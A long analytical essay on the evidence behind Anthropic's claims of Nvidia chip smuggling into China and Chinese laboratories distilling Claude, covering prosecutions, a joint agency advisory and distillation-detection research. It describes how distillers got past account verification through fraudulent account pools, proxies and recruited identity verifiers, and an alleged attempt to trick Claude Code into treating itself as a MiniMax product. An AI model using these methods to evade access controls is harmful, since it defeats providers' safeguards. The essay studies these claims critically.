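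The case has grown since then. In July 2026 Singapore charged three companies in the Aperia Group and a fourth, Luxuriate Your Life. Chua (2026) reported in *Nvidia chips case* that Aperia executives had allegedly told Dell, Super Micro and Asus between November 2023 and February 2025 that an Aperia company would be the servers' end user. In November police charged two more companies, which had allegedly acquired 917 servers from Aperia, and Shi Bingzhe, an officer of both. That brought the total charged to five people and six companies, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026). Shi is due back in court on 4 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Singapore Charges Shi Bingzhe and Two Firms in 917-Server Case* (2026).

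None of the charges described in these reports names a Chinese buyer. AsiaOne and Chua mention DeepSeek only to explain why American politicians had taken an interest in Singapore. Even convictions might not show whether DeepSeek was the buyer. Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, so its prosecutors need to prove that the defendants lied to suppliers or handled the proceeds, which they can do without establishing who finally received the servers. The allegation that DeepSeek was the buyer therefore remains unproven, and Anthropic was wrong to attribute it to the prosecutors.

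### Chips that DeepSeek could buy lawfully

Whether American chips in a Chinese data centre were smuggled depends on which chips they are and when the company bought them. Anthropic acknowledged in its comment that DeepSeek had built a cluster of 10,000 A100s, an older Nvidia AI chip, before export controls covered them. In its post the next day, Anthropic said that laboratories such as DeepSeek had made significant progress "using chips obtained before export controls went into effect". That is hard to reconcile with the claim that leading Chinese laboratories had to smuggle chips to keep up. DeepSeek may have used both lawful and smuggled chips, but Anthropic attributed its progress to the lawful ones in the post.

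Chinese companies also bought the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed to stay within the American limits. They could buy it without a licence until April 2025, when the Commerce Department began to require one. According to Anthropic's comment, Nvidia shipped about a million H20s to China in 2024, worth $12 billion, and Chinese firms ordered another $16 billion worth before the restriction. The 2024 sales alone were worth about thirty times as much as the Singapore case, so any explanation of how Chinese laboratories obtained American computing power in that period would have to start with Nvidia's legal sales.

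Anthropic listed the H20 orders and large Chinese purchases of chipmaking machines in 2023 under a heading that accused China of "evading export controls", but it described these purchases as stockpiling ahead of restrictions. Stockpiling can weaken a control, and it gives governments a good reason to act quickly and with little notice, but it is not smuggling. Because of the heading, an official could easily have mistaken it for another example of illegal trade.

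Some of Anthropic's other evidence suggests that smuggling had not made up for the controls. Anthropic quoted DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as saying that the embargo on high-end chips was the company's main constraint. A company that could smuggle all the chips it wanted would have little reason to complain about the embargo. Anthropic also cited an Epoch AI analysis which found that the computing power used to train Chinese models had grown threefold a year since late 2021, compared with fivefold for American ones. Smuggling and scarcity can exist together, because smuggled chips are expensive and arrive in uncertain quantities.

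### Nvidia's reply

Nvidia, which designs most of the chips, responded to Anthropic's post within two days. A spokesperson said that American firms should innovate rather than "tell tall tales" about large, heavy and sensitive electronics being smuggled in baby bumps or with lobsters. Nvidia also accused Anthropic of trying to "manipulate regulators to capture victory in AI" (Nolan, 2025, *Nvidia slams Anthropic for telling ‘tall tales’*).

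Nvidia was wrong to call the two anecdotes "tall tales", since customs officers had found the hardware. It was right that nobody could carry a modern AI server that way. Combs compared the size of Nvidia's Blackwell system to that of a car. But Nvidia's reply did not address the more plausible method, smuggling through shell companies. Anthropic had made this evasion easy, because its post described the baby bumps and the lobsters but included the Singapore case only as an unnamed part of "hundreds of millions of dollars worth of chips".

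Nvidia had an interest in the argument because tighter controls would reduce its sales. At about the same time, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that the Diffusion Rule would force Nvidia to "retreat from the rest of the world" unless the rule was significantly changed. Evidence that customers were passing Nvidia's chips to China would have strengthened the case for the rule and raised doubts about how well the company knew its customers.

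Anthropic also had commercial interests beyond hindering Chinese competitors. In its comment, it complained that a chip shortage was limiting American laboratories and said the industry could not build the necessary infrastructure both in the United States and abroad in the near term. A rule that kept more chips in the United States would have helped the companies that needed them there, including Anthropic. A spokesperson told Nolan that "national security is bigger than the interest of any single company" and called smuggling a "well-documented issue". Smuggling was well documented, but some of the evidence Anthropic cited was poor.

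### What prosecutors found later

Anthropic's general claim, that people were smuggling large numbers of AI chips into China, has held up much better than its examples. The claim was already reasonable in April 2025. In late 2023 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, thought the volume was fairly low but would rise. During 2024, according to Epoch AI, reporters at the New York Times, the Wall Street Journal and The Information found widespread evidence of banned chips reaching China. Anthropic cited The Information's January 2025 article on the trade, which was far more relevant than its lobster example.

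Unlike the Singapore charges, later US criminal cases allege a link to China. In one indictment, the U.S. Department of Justice alleged that a man named Hsu and the company Hao Global received more than $50 million in transfers from China to help fund a smuggling scheme. According to the indictment, the GPUs ultimately went to mainland China, Hong Kong and other destinations in violation of US export law. Prosecutors also charged the owner of a New York technology company and the head of a Beijing IT company's American subsidiary.

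This is probably the operation that Fox, a hardware writer at PC Gamer, valued at $160 million and linked to Nvidia's H200, a more powerful successor to the H100. The news came as the government was saying it would relax its restrictions on the H200. A later rule change does not excuse an earlier shipment, but the amount of smuggling depends partly on what Washington forbids at the time.

Another case involves Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro, one of the server makers that the Singapore defendants allegedly deceived. In *SuperMicro Allegedly Smuggled $2.5B in NVIDIA Chips to China With Fake Servers*, Zuhair reported allegations that chips worth billions of dollars had reached China and that people at the company had used fake servers to fool export control officers. If the allegations are true, this case is more than six times the size of the Singapore case. They also complicate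 Anthropic's account of shell companies exploiting gaps in American rules, since the alleged deception involved insiders at an American manufacturer.

Penalties are a less reliable guide to the size of the trade. Fortune (2026) reported in May that the Bureau of Industry and Security had announced nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures over 12 months for illegal transfers of semiconductor technology to China. However, $252 million of this, about 60 per cent, came from Applied Materials, which had shipped chipmaking equipment rather than AI chips.

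Officials have come to share Anthropic's concern about third countries. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a November rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, singled out Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil as having a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". That supports Anthropic's account of the smuggling routes. Anthropic also made a more ambitious claim, that leading laboratories depended on smuggling to stay near the frontier. Supporting it requires evidence of who received the chips and what they trained on them, which a shipping record that ends in Hong Kong can't provide.

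### Megaspeed and Huang's testimony

The most prominent investigation concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud computing company that bought Nvidia chips. According to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026), American authorities began investigating in 2024 after seeing signs that Megaspeed might have routed restricted chips to buyers in China. In May 2025 they asked Nvidia for records of its sales to the company, and in June Nvidia stopped selling to it. Anthropic did not mention Megaspeed in its comment, so the government was already pursuing a more important lead than any Anthropic gave it.

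Singapore had opened its own inquiry in February 2025. On 24 June the Bureau of Industry and Security carried out a post-shipment check at Megaspeed to confirm that exported goods were where the buyer had said they would be. Singapore police interviewed Megaspeed's then chief executive, Alice Huang, on the same day and impounded her passport. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026) explains that the servers had passed through Singapore to Malaysia and that police wanted to know whether they had gone elsewhere. The ministry complained that Super Micro had cooperated only to a limited extent and that the US Justice Department and the FBI had given little help despite repeated requests.

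In February 2026 the police concluded that they did not have enough evidence that Alice Huang had committed offences related to the declarations about the servers. But they found that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role at Megaspeed, and they issued her a stern warning. The authorities also barred her from returning to Singapore. In November the investigation of Megaspeed and six other people was still open.

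The US Commerce Department acted before Singapore had finished, filing a rule on 23 November 2026 that added Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List. Revell (2026), in *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal*, reported that this cut Megaspeed off from American-made semiconductors. Exporters may still apply for licences, but the department will presume it should refuse them.

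The department's stated reason was a "significant risk" that the companies were involved, "or becoming involved", in diverting advanced chips to unauthorised users or uses. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that the rule does not say a diversion occurred. The words "or becoming" cover companies that have not yet diverted anything, and a committee of officials can list a company without proving its case in court. ChinaTechNews missed this distinction in its headline, which said the department had acted "over China chip diversion". The listing is good evidence that officials were seriously worried about Megaspeed, but it does not confirm that smuggling took place.

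One of the seven companies, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba, the Chinese company that Anthropic had accused in June of copying Claude. Alibaba called the listing "erroneous" and said Apex had never diverted restricted chips. The two accusations are separate, and neither is evidence for the other.

The matter also brought Jensen Huang before the Senate. AsiaOne had reported on a relationship between him and Alice Huang, which drew new attention to Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed. On 3 December 2026 he testified that he now believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips (PBS News, *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*, 2026). Zuhair noted that Nvidia had previously said there were "no signs of diversions".

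Huang's admission is stronger evidence than another accusation from Anthropic would be, because Nvidia had a commercial reason to deny the problem and had done so for years. But Newsweek's *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported that he also said the company had complied with export controls, and a Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia. Lawmakers indicated they would continue to investigate.

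## What did Anthropic report about the copying of Claude?

Anthropic could use its own records to report on distillation, which it had not been able to do for chip smuggling. On 23 February 2026, eleven days after OpenAI's memo to the House China committee, Anthropic publicly accused the Chinese laboratories DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of distilling Claude in "industrial-scale campaigns". It counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

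### What the three laboratories wanted

MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges, nearly four-fifths of the total. It targeted Claude's skill at agentic coding (completing many-step programming jobs without supervision) and at coordinating other software tools. Anthropic said it had identified MiniMax from request metadata, the technical details sent with a prompt, and from the infrastructure behind the requests. It then checked the timing against MiniMax's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. This fits Anthropic's account, because a distiller wants to copy the strongest model available, but ordinary customers also switch quickly to new models.

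Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, had over 3.4 million exchanges with Claude. It tried to copy Claude's skills in coding, agentic tasks, data analysis, computer vision and operating a computer. Later it tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces. It used hundreds of accounts of different types, which made it harder to recognise that they belonged to one operation. Anthropic said the metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

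DeepSeek, the best-known of the three, had just over 150,000 exchanges with Claude, about 1 per cent of the total. It used Claude to grade answers and to write out the reasoning behind finished answers. It also asked for harmless alternatives to questions about dissidents, party leaders and authoritarianism. Anthropic thought this was probably to teach DeepSeek's own models to avoid censored subjects. The accounts shared payment methods and sent requests in coordinated patterns, and Anthropic said it had traced the accounts to specific researchers.

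DeepSeek's share of the copying was small, though its fame has tended to hide this. When Reuters recalled the disclosure four months later, it described a campaign by DeepSeek "and two other Chinese AI labs", and reminded readers of the stir DeepSeek's low-cost model had caused in January 2025. These figures gave officials more reason to ask about MiniMax, although a lab might learn more from 150,000 well-chosen exchanges than from millions of careless ones.

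Anthropic had "high confidence" in all three attributions and said that, in some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. A match with named employees is more specific than anything OpenAI had published about DeepSeek. But Anthropic published no account records or metadata, and the one prompt it printed was an approximation. It also reported that a single proxy network had run more than 20,000 accounts and mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests, but did not explain how it had separated the two when counting.

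Anthropic did not date the campaigns, so it is impossible to calculate the reporting lag. It discovered MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, but made the campaign public only after the release. It may have told officials earlier.

### The letter about Alibaba

Anthropic made its next accusation in a letter on 10 June 2026 to Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, the chair and the senior Democrat of the Senate Banking Committee. According to Freifeld (2026), in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, Anthropic reported more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June. It attributed them to operators affiliated with Alibaba, the e-commerce and technology group, and with Qwen, Alibaba's AI laboratory. Eastland, in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of ‘illicitly’ accessing AI models*,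 reported that White House officials also received the letter.

Over 45 days, that comes to about 640,000 exchanges a day. If all the accounts had been active throughout, each would have sent about 26 a day, which would not look unusual for someone who uses Claude at work. Some accounts probably sent far more, because distillers replace the ones Anthropic closes. The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude* noted that the total exceeded those of the three February campaigns combined. Anthropic said the operators targeted software engineering and agentic reasoning.

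Anthropic also told the senators what the copying might lead to. Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, quotes its warnings that distillation would turn American research spending into "a massive subsidy for our geopolitical competitors" and help China's army. Anthropic also warned that Chinese companies would match the cyber capabilities of Mythos Preview, a powerful model it had not released to the general public, sooner. Anthropic could not have confirmed these forecasts from its logs. It later said it had seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview, and Alibaba's operators had used the weaker Opus models. Its claim must therefore be that skills copied from Opus would help Alibaba build something like Mythos by itself.

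The letter came only five days after the last exchange Anthropic counted in it. The timing was also useful because the Pentagon had put Alibaba on its list of Chinese military companies on 8 June, as Anthropic pointed out in the letter, and the Banking Committee was to hold a hearing on AI on 11 June. At that hearing, Warren and other members called for the committee to take up a bill to keep advanced AI chips out of China, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *At AI Hearing, Warren Probes Witnesses on National Security, Economic Risks* (2026). Anthropic may have hurried because the campaign was recent, because the hearing was near, or both.

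### When did Anthropic find out?

Anthropic does not appear to have published when it first detected the campaign, so how long it took to report it is uncertain. It took 49 days to write to the senators if it noticed the first exchanges on 22 April, but a few days at most if it identified the campaign from old records in June. Either delay would be shorter if Anthropic had privately warned officials before writing the letter.

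There are signs that Anthropic was watching for Alibaba before 22 April. Tom's Hardware's *Alibaba bans Anthropic's Claude Code* describes hidden code in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, from a version released on 2 April. An Anthropic engineer, Thariq Shihipar, called the code an experiment, begun in March, to stop unauthorised resellers and protect against distillation. A Reddit user who took the program apart said that when someone connected through a proxy, the code compared the proxy's address with a list of Chinese domains and AI laboratories. The list reportedly included Baidu and ByteDance as well as Alibaba, so Anthropic may have had no particular suspicion of Alibaba. Still, if Anthropic was already checking for Alibaba's addresses, it had a good chance of noticing such a large campaign well before June.

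The campaign also continued after 5 June. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributed over 151 million exchanges to Alibaba between May and July, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 accounts. This count overlaps with the one in the letter, but even if it includes every exchange in the letter, another 122 million remain. Either Alibaba's use of Claude rose steeply after Anthropic complained to the Senate, or Anthropic had missed much of it in June.

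The daily rates below are averages. For the counts that run from May to July, they assume three full months.

| Company | Anthropic's account | Period counted | Exchanges | Per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February | Not given | Over 150,000 | Unknown |
| Moonshot | February | Not given | Over 3.4 million | Unknown |
| MiniMax | February | Not given | Over 13 million | Unknown |
| Alibaba | June | 22 April to 5 June | Over 28.8 million | 640,000 |
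| Alibaba | September | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | September | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | September | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | September | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | September | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

DeepSeek's traffic in two weeks of July was about 80 times its total in February, so DeepSeek no longer looked like a minor case. Part of the increase involved a new practice in which, according to Anthropic, DeepSeek and Moonshot silently passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude. Moonshot's customers, for example, received Claude's answers while believing that they were using Kimi. Anthropic said that both companies also collected exchanges of this kind for training, though each exchange began with a customer who wanted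 an answer, not with a prompt written to extract a skill.

Anthropic named two other companies in September without giving a count. It said SenseTime had bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude, and that MiniMax had set up its own proxy service through a shell company.

### What did Alibaba say?

Alibaba said little about the allegation. It did not immediately respond to Reuters and had no comment for Bloomberg. Tom's Hardware wrote that it had "denied wrongdoing" but quoted no denial, while Shopifreaks' *Alibaba bans employees from using Anthropic’s Claude Code* (2026), citing CNBC, said in July that Alibaba had not publicly addressed the allegation. Alibaba therefore seems to have neither admitted nor specifically denied the copying. It did contest the Pentagon's listing in court and deny any military affiliation. That dispute may have given it legal reasons to say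 little about anything else, so its silence isn't much evidence for or against the copying.

Alibaba responded by forbidding employees to use Claude Code at work from 10 July, citing the risk of a "back door" after the discovery of the hidden code. The ban suggests that some staff had been using it. An Alibaba programmer who used Claude through a proxy to write ordinary software would have broken Anthropic's rules without distilling anything. Anthropic said in September that Alibaba had also used Claude to help build its internal systems for developing models, but did not say how many of the exchanges were for that purpose.

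Others in China said more. Chen and Zhang quoted Tian Feng, a former dean of SenseTime's research institute, who accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder". Less than three months later, Anthropic named SenseTime as a distiller. China's Commerce Ministry rejected separate American accusations against Moonshot and argued that distillation was common in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*.

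### From distillation to chip controls

In its February disclosure, Anthropic argued that export controls hold back distillation as well as ordinary training, because distillation at scale also requires advanced chips. Chinese laboratories had kept producing strong models despite the controls, and some people had concluded that clever engineering could make up for a shortage of chips. Anthropic replied that this progress depended in significant part on distillation. In its June letter, it repeated its support for controls on advanced chips.

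The reply to the objection is reasonable but incomplete. If a laboratory copied an ability, its model isn't proof that its engineers could have developed that ability with fewer chips. Just Security likewise concluded that China's efficiency gains "did not rest on engineering alone", but it relied on disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so it was not independent confirmation. However, laboratories still gain the abilities they copy, and Anthropic acknowledged that distillation "undermines" the controls by letting Chinese laboratories close the gap in another way.

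The claim that copying requires advanced chips is harder to assess. Claude answers a distiller's questions on chips Anthropic uses, so the distiller needs little more than an account and an internet connection to collect the answers. It needs its own chips to train the student model, and more of them if it uses reinforcement learning, because the student then has to produce many attempts for the teacher to grade. Large-scale distillation therefore does take chips, but its importance for export controls depends on whether it takes fewer than developing the same ability without a teacher.

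In September, Anthropic wrote that distillation provides capabilities at "a fraction of the time, computational power, and cost" of independent development. One could therefore draw the opposite conclusion from the February disclosure, that copying lets a company manage with fewer chips and that a chip shortage gives it a reason to copy.

The right conclusion depends on how tight the controls are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a laboratory needs 1,000 chips to develop a skill independently and 200 to develop it by distillation. If controls leave it with 300 chips, they push it into distillation and it still acquires the skill, whereas 100 chips would be too few for either method. Anthropic's argument holds only in the second case, and in February the company did not estimate how many chips any of the three campaigns had needed.

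Alibaba's chip supply depended partly on Washington. Tom's Hardware reported that in 2026 the US government had cleared about ten Chinese firms, including Alibaba, to buy up to 75,000 H200 chips each, though Beijing discouraged the purchases. If Alibaba used such chips to train Qwen on Claude's answers, withholding the licences would have slowed the training. But chip controls would not have stopped Alibaba from collecting the answers. *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* (Osmonbekov, 2026) quotes Kevin Wolf, a former Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, as saying that querying a model through an API "is not exporting the model".

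Anthropic's account of the copying is also in some tension with its 2025 claim that leading Chinese laboratories had to smuggle chips to keep up. Smuggling and copying can both contribute to the laboratories' progress, but attributing more of it to copying leaves less to attribute to smuggled chips. Anthropic recommended the same policy in both accounts.

### The accounts that got through

These reports also amounted to an admission that tens of thousands of false accounts had passed Anthropic's own checks. Anthropic had known about the danger for months. In September 2025, it barred companies under Chinese control from using Claude, wherever they were based, and gave distillation as one of its reasons, according to Data STUDIO's *Claude Completely Banned for Chinese Companies*.

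In February Anthropic said that distillers had most often exploited the access routes it offered to educational users, security researchers and start-ups, and that it had strengthened verification for all three. The campaign it attributed to Alibaba began two months later. In September Anthropic reported that Alibaba had used a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, with disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and connections that looked like home internet lines. It said that when it banned these accounts, Alibaba quickly switched to a second pool.

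Better checks would not have kept everyone out. Uren describes a grey market that sells Chinese customers access to American models, with foreign phone numbers and forged identity documents. If a forgery fails, agents recruit real people in poorer countries to complete the identity check in person. Students, hobbyists and AI companies all use these services, so the resellers would have customers even if no lab were distilling Claude. Anthropic concluded that "no company can solve this alone". That is fair, but it also shifts attention from Anthropic's own checks to the help it wanted from others.

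The same weakness became clear on 12 June, two days after the letter about Alibaba, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Office of Senator Gillibrand's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) says that Anthropic "had no reliable way to verify users’ nationality in real time". Within hours, Anthropic had to disable both models for everyone.

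## How well have the distillation claims held up?

Since early 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic have claimed that people copied American models on a large scale, that the Chinese companies they named were responsible, and that copying explains much of those companies' progress. A developer's logs can support the first two claims, but the third needs other evidence because logs can't show how good a rival's model would have been without the copied answers.

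### Signs of copying

Google has also reported copying, based on its own records. According to Lawfare, it said in February 2026 that one attack on its Gemini models had involved 100,000 queries. Google named no attacker, so its report is evidence that copying happens but not of who does it. xAI seems to have published nothing comparable, although American agencies list its Grok models among those that Chinese companies copied.

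Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all compete with the developers they suspect, so evidence from outside their own logs is useful. Some Chinese models have misidentified their maker. *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3 described itself as "an AI language model created by OpenAI". A model trained on another model's answers can learn to identify itself as that model.

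This mistake is too common to prove much. *Just Ask* (2026) reports that 11 of 41 models named the wrong developer when questioned. Models from AllenAI in the United States and Mistral in France were among those that named OpenAI or Anthropic. A model that identifies itself as ChatGPT has probably been trained on ChatGPT's answers, but those answers may have come from public web pages.

Better evidence comes from people close to the Chinese laboratories. In late November 2026, a person familiar with Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, told Reuters that increasingly effective safeguards against distillation had helped to delay the company's next model (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times, 2026). Another person told Reuters that safeguards had also slowed Moonshot's work. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*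 (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot had begun distilling Google's and Meta's models instead.

Two anonymous sources told Reuters that safeguards against copying had slowed two companies, which could only happen if the companies were copying. Neither company immediately responded to Reuters. But the sources described delays inside the laboratories, which American developers can't see in their logs, and they had no obvious reason to help OpenAI or Anthropic make their case.

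### The September advisory

On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) backed the accusations in a joint cybersecurity advisory on Chinese distillation. They wrote that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Z.AI and another Chinese developer, StepFun, had extracted billions of tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) from American models since at least late 2024. They thought the Chinese government probably knew about the extraction, and they called distillation "the critical core" of the companies' model development.

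The agencies said that Z.AI had distilled billions of tokens of GPT-5.5 data by mid-2026, and that StepFun had used Claude and GPT models to improve the coding skills of its Step 4 model. They also alleged that MiniMax had tried to trick Claude Code into treating itself as a MiniMax product. *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan, 2026) called this level of detail "unusually specific".

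It is hard to tell how much of this the agencies found out themselves. Some of it, such as the judgement about the Chinese government or the statement that teams of developers shared premium subscriptions bought in bulk, could have come from American intelligence. The agencies may also have had another source for their accusation against StepFun, which does not appear in Anthropic's published counts. But developers could have supplied much of the material privately, as Anthropic says it does with technical indicators. The only document the agencies cite in their account of DeepSeek is the company's own technical report on V3, which they cite for its published training cost. If the rest came from OpenAI and Anthropic, the advisory repeats their claims with more authority but adds no new evidence.

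The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a Washington think tank, published *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* in October 2026. The paper describes Anthropic's exchange counts as "provider-reported allegations, not independently verified counts".

The agencies also got dates wrong. They wrote that between late 2024 and mid-2025 DeepSeek had distilled 12 American models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September. Both American models came out after the period the agencies gave and too late to help train the original V3 or R1.

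The problem affects most of the list, since at least eight of the 12 models came out after R1, including all four versions of Claude, both versions of Gemini and Grok 4. The list also leaves out o1, the OpenAI model closest to R1 in method and the obvious one for DeepSeek to have copied.

DeepSeek kept releasing updated models under the V3 and R1 names, and the agencies may have meant these. For example, an updated V3 from late 2025 could have been trained on GPT-5's outputs, although the period the agencies gave would still be wrong. The errors make the advisory poor evidence about the first R1, the model that caused the alarm in January 2025, but they don't clear DeepSeek of copying.

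Parts of the Moonshot list are odd too. It includes GPT-3, which dates from 2020, and GPT-oss-20b, which had no restricted capabilities to extract because OpenAI published it for anyone to download. The agencies also wrote that Moonshot had used "significant Claude Fable 5 data" to train Kimi K3. But Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who helped to build the open model Olmo 3, argues in *How distillation is used today* that, given the timeline, Fable 5 probably had no effect on Kimi K3, though it could help later models.

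The case against Moonshot doesn't depend on Fable 5. Anthropic has twice accused the company based on its own records, and Constantin notes that OpenAI has separately accused users linked to Moonshot of trying to extract its models' reasoning. Reuters' source then described Moonshot's copying from a different perspective. There is less public evidence against StepFun, and almost all of it consists of the agencies' assertions.

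### What DeepSeek denied

DeepSeek gave its fullest answer in September 2025, when *Nature* published its paper on R1. DeepSeek's researchers told the paper's peer reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models (*Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, Scientific American, 2025).

In the paper's supplement, the researchers acknowledged that some of the web pages used to train V3-Base, R1's base model, contained "a significant number of OpenAI-model-generated answers", from which the model might have learned indirectly. But in a passage that Stanford CRFM quotes, they said they had not intentionally included synthetic data from OpenAI in the last phase of V3-Base's initial training.

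This denial is narrower than OpenAI's accusation. OpenAI had also said that DeepSeek's employees used OpenAI's models to grade answers and filter data, which a company could do without copying any reasoning examples. The denial also doesn't cover Claude or Gemini, or the later models that concern Anthropic. Outsiders can't check it because DeepSeek did not publish the training data. A critic complained in Springer Nature Communities' *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper* that the main text of the *Nature* paper describes the data in only one sentence.

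Still, DeepSeek made a definite statement to a scientific journal, and its researchers' reputations would suffer if the statement were proved false. OpenAI has published nothing as definite about R1. In the published part of its letter, OpenAI stops short of saying that DeepSeek trained R1 on the extracted outputs. The two accounts are compatible if DeepSeek's staff used OpenAI's models for grading, filtering or experiments that didn't feed into R1.

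Others have denied the claims only in general terms or not at all. China's embassy in Washington called an April 2026 White House accusation baseless, according to Particle.news' *White House Says China Is Running 'Industrial-Scale' Campaigns*, but that denial does not address any particular company's accounts or models.

### Looking for the teacher in the student

If nobody will publish logs or training data, researchers can look for traces of a teacher model in the finished student model. *Who Taught You That?* (Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues, 2025) found that shared words and phrases were unreliable for identifying a student's teacher, although grammatical patterns did better.

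Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, developed a method that compares a model with an earlier version of itself. They collect answers from several possible teachers and measure how well each version predicts them. Their score for an answer is

score = *L*(earlier version) − *L*(later version),

where *L* is the average surprise per token, a number that falls as a model gets better at predicting the text. Suppose that the earlier version's surprise at Claude's answers is 1.2 and the later version's is 0.7, while its surprise at Gemini's answers falls only from 1.1 to 0.9. Claude scores 0.5 and Gemini 0.2, so Claude is the likelier teacher. Subtracting the two numbers matters because some teachers write text that any model finds easy to predict.

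To test the method, the researchers trained small models on answers from known teachers and kept the 19 students that had improved. The method identified the right teacher every time. In one test, 32 training examples were enough. It also correctly picked R1 from ten candidates for each of seven publicly available models that others had trained on R1's output.

However, the method requires access to the teacher's reasoning. When the researchers hid R1's reasoning traces and used only its final answers, it failed to identify R1 as the teacher of any of the seven models. This seriously limits its use for checking the American accusations, because OpenAI and Anthropic usually hide such traces.

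Telling whether a model learned from any of the suspected teachers is also harder than picking the most likely one. With a threshold set on their own small models, the researchers' test was right in 85.5 per cent of cases involving those models but only 53.6 per cent of cases involving the publicly available models, barely better than chance. Accuracy on the public models rose to 92.9 per cent when the researchers set the threshold using other models distilled from R1. In a separate test on their own models, using a teacher for which they had not set the threshold, accuracy was 60.5 per cent. In that test, the method wrongly reported distillation in 5 of 19 cases where the researchers had removed the true teacher from the suspects.

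When they applied the method to R1, o1 ranked near the top of the list, which fits OpenAI's suspicion, but so did QwQ-32B-Preview, a Chinese model from Alibaba's Qwen family released two months before R1. They also checked R1 for frequent use of unusual Unicode characters, a habit peculiar to o1 and its successor o3, and found signs of it. The signal was about 13 times as strong as in small models they had trained on o1's answers. The gap may partly reflect how much R1 differed from the older DeepSeek model they compared it with.

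Rawat and colleagues found a similar signal in GPT-OSS, OpenAI's own downloadable model, and signs that a later version of QwQ had learned from R1. Modern models have learned from one another so often that it is difficult to isolate one influence. They call these results "a preliminary exploration", and the study isn't fully independent of the accuser, OpenAI, which helped to fund it and employs one of its six authors. The results make it more plausible that R1 learned from o1's text, but they can't show whether that text came from accounts DeepSeek controlled, another model or the web.

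### How much does copying help?

The three agencies inferred from the "sheer scale" and sophistication of the distillation that it was the core of the companies' work. Both suggest that the companies found copying useful. But copying is also cheaper than the alternatives, so the companies might do a great deal of it even if each exchange added little.

When Anthropic made its first disclosure in February 2026, Lambert tried to estimate the benefit in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* He wrote that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect on its next model. For Moonshot and MiniMax, he assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, for a total of 150 to 400 billion tokens. By comparison, Olmo 3's fine-tuning used about 20 billion tokens of example answers. Lambert therefore thought the copied data could meaningfully improve the later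 stages of training, but did not consider it "a crucial factor" in the Chinese laboratories' achievements there.

Anthropic's later counts weaken the DeepSeek part of this estimate. Anthropic recorded more than 12 million exchanges over two weeks in July, which would come to about 120 to 300 billion tokens on Lambert's assumption. But some of these exchanges were customers' questions that DeepSeek had passed on, and they may have been less useful for training.

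Lambert mainly argues that a developer can use a teacher model's answers to start a model off in a new domain, but then has to improve it through reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts. He thinks distillation is becoming less important as developers do more of this reinforcement learning. The strongest model also isn't always the best teacher, and data from a stronger model sometimes makes a student worse.

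*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (Beren, 2026) makes a similar case. Reinforcement learning works only if the model sometimes succeeds, because training rewards successful attempts to make them more common. Even one success in 50 attempts can be enough. Copied examples can provide the first successes. Beren argues that developers can also get them by sampling many attempts and keeping the good ones, or by paying Chinese experts to write solutions, though both methods are less convenient.

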